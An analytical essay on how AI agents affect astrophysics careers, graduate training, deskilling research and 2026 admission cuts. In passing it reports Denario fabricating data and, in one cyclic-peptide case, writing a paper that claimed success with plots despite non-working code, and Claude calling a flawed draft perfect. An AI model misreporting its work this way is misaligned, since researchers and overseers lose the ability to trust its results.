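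The group at the Center for Astrophysics argued about this in front of Sokol. Some thought that language models were democratising science by helping people who don't speak English. Others thought it undemocratic for science to depend on subscriptions to some of the richest companies in the world. Both can be true, because a researcher in Chennai who pays $20 a month has more access than before, but would lose it if the price rose to $2,000, which a Harvard professor could probably still pay.

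Journals' defences against the flood of papers could also undo much of the gain. An editor who can't check every paper will be tempted to favour authors from universities they recognise, and Vishniac's arbitrary gatekeeping would fall mainly on unknown authors. Disclosure rules are fairer to outsiders because authors must state how they did the work, not where. But disclosure helps an unknown author only if a referee has time to read the paper.

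## Which scientific jobs are most exposed, and how scientists would be trained

In the discussion around the Princeton meeting, graduate students were considered the scientists with the most to fear from AI, and tenured professors the least. *The Forbidden Fruit Has Already Been Bitten* doesn't rank postdocs separately, but its reasoning puts them in between, along with collaborators who join a project for one technical skill.

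This order depends more on contracts than on what agents can do. The 90% estimate was about a senior professor's own work, so if agents displaced the people whose work they did best, he would be among the first to lose his job.

Graduate students are exposed because departments admit new ones every year and can save money by making fewer offers, without dismissing anyone. Supervisors also give beginners projects with known methods and a clear endpoint, which suit agents best. According to the essay, a model can finish a student's twelve-month first-year project in an evening.

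A postdoc's contract usually runs out after two or three years, and a group that needs to save money can decide not to advertise the next one. Groups often hire postdocs for a particular skill, like the postdoc who measured spectra for Yuan-Sen Ting before an agent redid the measurements. But postdocs can supervise agents better than students can, because they have seen more wrong results. A group that can afford only one person might therefore choose a postdoc with an AI subscription over a student.

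Collaborators who join a paper for one calculation mostly have salaries from somewhere else, so they stand to lose a co-authorship rather than their income. A co-authorship matters more to a young scientist trying to become known than to a professor. Kipping expects collaborations to shrink to two or three people who need one another.

He considers tenured professors fairly safe, because a university would have to dissolve itself to get rid of them. That overstates it a little, since American universities can dismiss tenured staff in a financial emergency and sometimes close departments. They can also leave a post empty when its holder retires, so the number of professorships can fall even if current professors keep their jobs.

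According to the essay, agents also change which abilities matter most in physics. The advantage used to go to people who could solve differential equations in their heads or write complicated simulations. Now it supposedly goes to people who can divide a problem into pieces and stay patient when a model is repeatedly and confidently wrong. Matthew Schwartz's experiment with Claude only partly supports this. He needed patience, but he also needed to know the physics well enough to see that the central formula was wrong. Rafael Martínez-Galarza told Sokol that he was in a "sweet spot" because he had learned to code and to supervise students before AI arrived. Today's beginners may not get the chance to learn these skills before they start using AI.

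### What a student costs

The essay compares a doctoral student, who costs about $100,000 a year in salary, health insurance and tuition, with a model subscription that costs $20 a month. On those figures, the student costs about 400 times as much.

At $300 a month, which is closer to what the professor paid, the ratio falls to about 28. The figure for the student is also too high, because the tuition goes back to the student's own university and many students earn part of their pay by teaching.

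The larger omission is the supervisor's time. Schwartz's estimates for his own paper allow a rough comparison, assuming he would have met a second-year student for an hour a week, 50 weeks a year.

| Who does the work | Time to finish | Direct cost | Schwartz's hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second-year student | 1 to 2 years | $100,000 to $200,000 | 50 to 100 |
| Claude, at $300 a month | 2 weeks | About $150 | 50 to 60 |

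On these assumptions, Claude took about as much of the professor's attention as a student might have, but within two weeks. If his time is worth $150 an hour, the paper cost roughly $8,400 with Claude, and nearly all of that was for his time. With a student it would have cost between $107,500 and $215,000, or 13 to 26 times as much. The comparison leaves out that the money spent on a student also pays for part of a physicist's training.

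Kipping could imagine someone asking why anybody should spend five years training a scientist if there may be no scientists in the familiar sense by the time the training ends. He said he didn't endorse the argument. A speaker in New York had already made a version of it to a room full of students.

### Denario and the talk at New York University

In September 2025, a guest speaker at New York University's physics department ran Denario during his talk and asked why anyone should wait months for a student to finish a project when an AI could give the answer within an hour. Matthew Daunt, then a senior graduate student there, later told Sokol that the remark about not needing students "kind of pissed me off". Some of the papers that appeared behind the speaker were obviously silly and others were plausible. Daunt called it "a very bizarre talk" because even Denario's most impressive results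 didn't look scientifically useful.

His complaint that he wasn't cattle was about how a university should treat people, and better software wouldn't resolve it. His complaint about quality is easier to test because Denario's developers have published a good deal about its performance.

Denario is a team of agents with separate jobs. The user uploads a dataset and a description of it. Two agents then propose and refine a project, others search the literature to check whether it has been done, and others plan the analysis. The next group writes, debugs and runs the code and interprets the results. The last agents write a paper and review it. The Simons Foundation's *Meet Denario* (2025) reports that the developers ran the whole process hundreds of times on data from 12 disciplines. About a tenth of the outputs contained an interesting question or finding, and experts judged most of them unsuitable.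 Denario sometimes made up data, so the developers added an instruction not to.

The worst failure involved cyclic peptides, small ring-shaped molecules built like pieces of protein. In *The Denario project*, Villaescusa-Navarro, Bolliet and colleagues (2025) report that the agents repeatedly failed to write working code to design these molecules. The writing agent then produced a paper that claimed success and included plots, although the program lacked the part that was supposed to solve the problem. The developers saw this kind of cheating only once.

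Denario's developers also had 13 of its papers scored from 0 to 10, where 5 meant a normal paper. Three papers scored below 5, most scored above it, and some got 8 or 9. But these scores are weak evidence, because each paper had only one scorer, a team member who knew that an AI had written it. The developers compare Denario to a good undergraduate or an early graduate student, which is a more modest assessment and probably nearer the truth.

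If one output in ten is interesting, an expert who needs two hours to read each paper would spend 20 hours for every interesting one, and would still have to check whether it was right. The experts who can do this work were once graduate students themselves. The success rate is very likely higher now, because Denario used models from 2025 and agents have improved a great deal since. But Francisco Villaescusa-Navarro, one of the lead developers, called Denario an assistant and "not a replacement for an actual scientist", which contradicts what the speaker told the students.

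Several of the developers returned to the subject in June 2026 in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026). They suggest that perhaps the overwhelming majority of papers extend or recombine what is already known, and that AI can do this on an enormous scale. People would then decide which possibilities matter and invent new ways of thinking about a field. But students nearly always start with papers that extend what is known. If agents write those, students would have to begin with the hardest part of the job. Jimenez and colleagues worry that people who hand difficult work to AI will lose their patience with uncertainty, and they call for new kinds of training, but they don't say in any of their seven recommendations what that training would consist of.

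### Claude as a second-year student

Schwartz compared Claude to students at different stages of Harvard's doctoral programme. Theory students there spend their first year mostly in classes. In their second year they get a well-defined project that is sure to work, and from the third year they take on open-ended problems and choose their own direction. He thinks models reached the first-year level around August 2025, when GPT-5 could do the coursework, and that Claude Opus 4.5 was at the second-year level by December.

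A graduate student at the Center for Astrophysics told Sokol that ranking Claude as a second-year student made everyone in the office obsolete until their third year, but doubted that replacing them would be so easy. The ranking describes the kind of project Claude could finish under supervision. In other ways, Claude was very different from a second-year student. It did a check in about five minutes that might have taken a student two weeks. It also handed over a complete draft after three days and called it perfect, which Schwartz says no student would have done.

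By the autumn of 2026, the best agents were much better at calculation than second-year students, but they could not yet reliably carry out whole projects, which students take on from the third year. But students reach that stage by doing second-year projects.

### How routine work trains judgement

Schwartz admits to a conflict of interest. He says the routine fitting and statistics that Claude did for him are one of the main ways graduate students learn, but that handing this work over was "a welcome relief to me".

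Suppose a student plots the brightness of a star, and it appears to have tripled overnight. The student spends a day finding out that two data files use different units. After thirty such days, the student can often look at a graph and suspect the units straight away. An agent would probably have corrected the units before drawing the graph, so the student would have a better plot but wouldn't know that anything had been wrong.

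Minas Karamanis argues that hours spent in confusion build the understanding needed later for original work. In a passage that Sokol quotes, he writes of a student who lets the machine do the thinking, "You've forfeited the experience that the time was supposed to give you." Rodrigo Córdova Rosado fears that astronomy could bring about its own disappearance within 50 years, because "nobody will know how to do anything". Data & Society's *Could This Be the Last Generation of Graduate Students?* adds that graduate students also absorb a field's habits of interpretation from the people around them, which they can't do if there are no places for them.

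Kipping expects scientists to lose skills in coding, mathematics and independent problem-solving. He compares this with how drivers lost their mental maps of their surroundings when they started following satellite navigation.

The comparison is less gloomy than he intends, since most drivers have given up very little by relying on satellite navigation. It is usually right, and drivers can tell when it has taken them to the wrong place. A physicist whose agent has copied a formula from the wrong system may not notice, because the resulting graph can look exactly as expected. The comparison also concerns people who once knew how to find their own way, whereas new students might never learn to do the work themselves.

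### Experiments on learning with AI

In the experiment closest to a young astronomer's situation, Shen and Tamkin had professional software engineers learn an unfamiliar programming library. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such trials, those who had AI scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards and weren't significantly faster at the work. Engineers who engaged with the AI's answers tended to learn as usual, while those who handed the job over learned less. But the engineers chose how to use the AI, so the keener ones may simply have asked better questions.

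The same review describes trials with a total of 1,222 participants. AI improved people's results while they had it but worsened them once it was gone. Without it, people who had used AI did about 0.42 standard deviations worse than those who hadn't, which puts the average AI user below roughly two thirds of the other group. The harm was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

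Some of these results are harder to interpret because the students with AI also worked faster. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students with AI finished one task in an average of 5.9 minutes, compared with 11.4 for those without it. Right after the session, 48% of the AI group could accurately recall a line of the code they had submitted, compared with 85% of the other group. At a later test, 41% of the AI group couldn't recall any line, compared with 4% of the other group. But the AI group had spent about half as long on that task, and could have used the time they saved to learn something else. Forgetting a line of code also doesn't prove that a student couldn't write a new one.

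Supervisors may have trouble noticing the problem. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested people on logic puzzles and found that their results with AI overstated what they could do alone. People who had asked for AI's help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. Some of that gap may have existed beforehand, because people who find puzzles hard are more likely to ask for help.

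One good experiment, however, found that AI helped students learn. Contractor and Reyes, in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), gave some students AI while they studied and then tested everyone without it. A study session alone raised scores by about one standard deviation, and AI added roughly another quarter of a standard deviation. A smaller advantage remained a week later. According to the review, the gains went mainly to students who had the AI explain concepts, while those who had it produce text lost their gains when they could no longer use it.

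*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) covers a much longer period, following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose activity suggested that AI was replacing their practice generally improved more slowly. The pattern was absent among users who had made the rosters for two leading international contests. The researchers think that contests which forbid AI keep people who use it in place of practice out of this elite group, so the pattern's absence there doesn't show that talented people are immune.

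Experienced doctors may lose skills too, judging by a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. Four Polish centres had introduced AI that spots growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared only the three months before with the three months after and did not assign patients at random, so a change in the patients or the workload might explain part of the drop.

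None of these studies followed physicists, and most of the experiments measured learning over hours or days, whereas a doctorate takes five years or more. Still, several of them suggest that asking AI for an explanation seems to do little harm and may help, while asking for the finished answer tends to leave people worse at doing the work themselves.

### Skills that astronomers gave up before

People who worry less about deskilling can point out that astronomers have been abandoning skills for centuries. Sokol mentions hairdressers who found work calculating logarithms after the French Revolution executed their aristocratic customers. At Harvard, women measured galaxies on glass plates by hand. Photography had already made it unnecessary to look through the telescope. Hardly any astronomer today could calculate a table of logarithms, and astronomy hasn't suffered for it.

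Those losses were harmless mainly because the tools that replaced the skills were reliable. A calculator almost never gets a logarithm wrong, and an astronomer can use a logarithm correctly without knowing how to calculate it. It seems safe to drop a skill if the tool that replaces it rarely fails, or if anyone can see when it has failed.

By that standard, students could already give up quite a lot. Nobody needs to place the labels on a graph by hand, because a misplaced label is obvious. Students may not even need to do some of the algebra, now that GPT-6 Astra has found errors in experts' solutions. But agents still fail at most whole projects, often because of bad reasoning hidden in a tidy paper, and it takes a trained person to find the fault. Physicists don't know how much algebra someone has to do by hand before they can recognise bad reasoning in somebody else's, because until recently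 everybody did all of it.

### How training might change

Departments could have students complete a first project without agents and allow agents afterwards, which is the order in which Martínez-Galarza learned. They could also test students without AI, as the programming contests do, for instance by asking a student to derive a result from their own paper at a blackboard. A student who had only passed on an agent's derivation would find that difficult.

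Students could also learn from agents' mistakes. Córdova Rosado used Claude to write a general relativity textbook in about two hours, with sample problems and figures, and was checking it for errors when Sokol visited. A supervisor could give students a chapter like that and ask them to find what is wrong. This would be closer to the work they will do than a problem sheet is. But Córdova Rosado already knew the subject, and a beginner might just learn the errors.

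Schwartz tells students to buy the $20 subscription and find out what the models are bad at, instead of giving up after the first made-up answer. He recommends experimental science to those who want a career. He thinks that in about ten years theoretical physics might be like music theory or French literature, a subject for people who enjoy thinking in a certain way. Universities rarely employ large numbers of people in those subjects.

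The disadvantages of slow training fall mostly on the supervisor. A group whose students spend a year working by hand will publish less than a rival that gives the same work to agents, and the rival can hire those students when they graduate. Each group would therefore do best if the others did the training. Jimenez and colleagues want promotion to depend more on depth and reproducibility than on the number of papers. That would reduce the penalty for training students properly, but it wouldn't stop rivals from hiring them.

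### Choosing applicants with AI

The Princeton professor reportedly found that AI made screening graduate applicants faster, more accurate and more reliable. The Institute doesn't award degrees, so he may have been helping a university, or the essay may be wrong and the applicants were seeking postdoc positions.

He could easily have known that it was faster. Accuracy is harder to judge, because it takes years to see whether a department chose well. Language models good enough for the job had existed for only two or three years, so even the first people he screened with them would hardly have finished a doctorate. He may have meant that the AI's assessments matched his own.

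The criteria for selecting students are also hard to choose. Kipping wondered how to select them when coding and mathematical technique might count for much less in five years. A model that favours applicants who resemble past successes would select for those same abilities. Jimenez and colleagues warn that AI may reward grant proposals for resembling the past, and it could reward applicants for the same reason.

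If many departments relied on the same model, applicants would also find it harder to escape its mistakes. Suppose each of five departments has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a good applicant. If they judge independently, all five will reject the applicant about 0.2% of the time. If they all follow one model that always gives the same verdict, that rises to 30%. The true difference would be smaller because human committees share prejudices too.

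### Admissions and funding in 2026

American departments were admitting fewer students in 2026, but AI was not the only pressure on them. Ethan Vishniac told Sokol that the situation for young scientists was "nightmarish" at a time when the field also faced deep funding cuts and threats to foreign students' visas. David Hogg asked whether "the AI revolution in astronomy" could be postponed.

The decline began too early for agents to be the main cause. In April 2025 the American Institute of Physics (AIP) surveyed the chairs of 115 departments. From their answers it predicted that federal cuts would reduce the number of first-year students in physics and astronomy that autumn by about 600, or about 13%, according to Physics Today's *Physics, astronomy graduate admissions in the US expected to shrink* (2025). AIP notes that the government then paused interviews for student visas. APS News (2026)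 reports that a follow-up study in December confirmed the prediction. All this happened before the Princeton meeting, and before Schwartz had shown that Claude could finish a second-year project.

The pattern of the decline also points to money and visas. The number of new international students in physics fell by more than 13%, according to AIP (2026). MATR's *As Universities Cut Back Research New Ph.D. Enrollment in the Sciences Dropped* (2026), which links to a *New York Times* story, reports that new Ph.D. enrollment across the sciences fell by 10% in 2025, mostly among students from abroad, though fewer Americans started too. Visa problems would produce that pattern, whereas a professor who preferred Claude to a student would have no reason to care where the student came from. Americans also don't seem to have lost interest in doctorates, since a source quoted by The College Fix says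 that domestic applications rose by 3% while international ones fell substantially.

In December 2025, a month before the meeting at the neighbouring Institute for Advanced Study, Princeton University said that most of its graduate programmes would admit fewer people because of uncertainty about the budget and research funding (Bonette, 2025, *Princeton's Graduate School Will Extend Fewer Offers to Applicants*). More than 50 leading research universities admitted 15% fewer doctoral students for the autumn of 2026, and the *New York Times* report quoted in Political Wire's *Research Universities Are Admitting Fewer Ph.D.s* (2026) attributes this partly to chaotic federal funding. AIP also found that the difficulties of physics and astronomy programmes had grown since the year before.

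*Astronomy, Materials Science Awards Plummet at NSF* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the National Science Foundation's astronomy grants fell steeply and its physics grants fell less. *Funding Cuts, Public Trust, and AI Dominate Concerns for Physical Scientists* (McKenzie, 2026) describes a survey that found nearly a fifth of physical scientists had lost federal funding since early 2025. AI was also among their main concerns, but that doesn't show that any of them had lost jobs to it.

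AI could still be affecting which positions survive. A professor who must cut one of three posts may be more willing to cut the student's if Claude can do the student's analysis, and the university would record the loss as a budget cut. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing theory groups with laboratory groups, where agents replace less of the work, or by studying countries whose science budgets held steady. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for physics or astronomy, or good figures on whether groups are hiring fewer postdocs because of agents.

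The cuts may also make students more vulnerable to AI later. The National Science Foundation's graduate fellowships support students directly, so a professor doesn't have to pay them from a research grant or consider whether an AI agent would be cheaper. Zhang (2026) reports in *NSF Graduate Research Fellowships Expected to Fall Next Year* that the agency expects to award far fewer fellowships in 2027. More students will then depend on a professor's grant, and on the professor choosing to fund them rather than an AI subscription.
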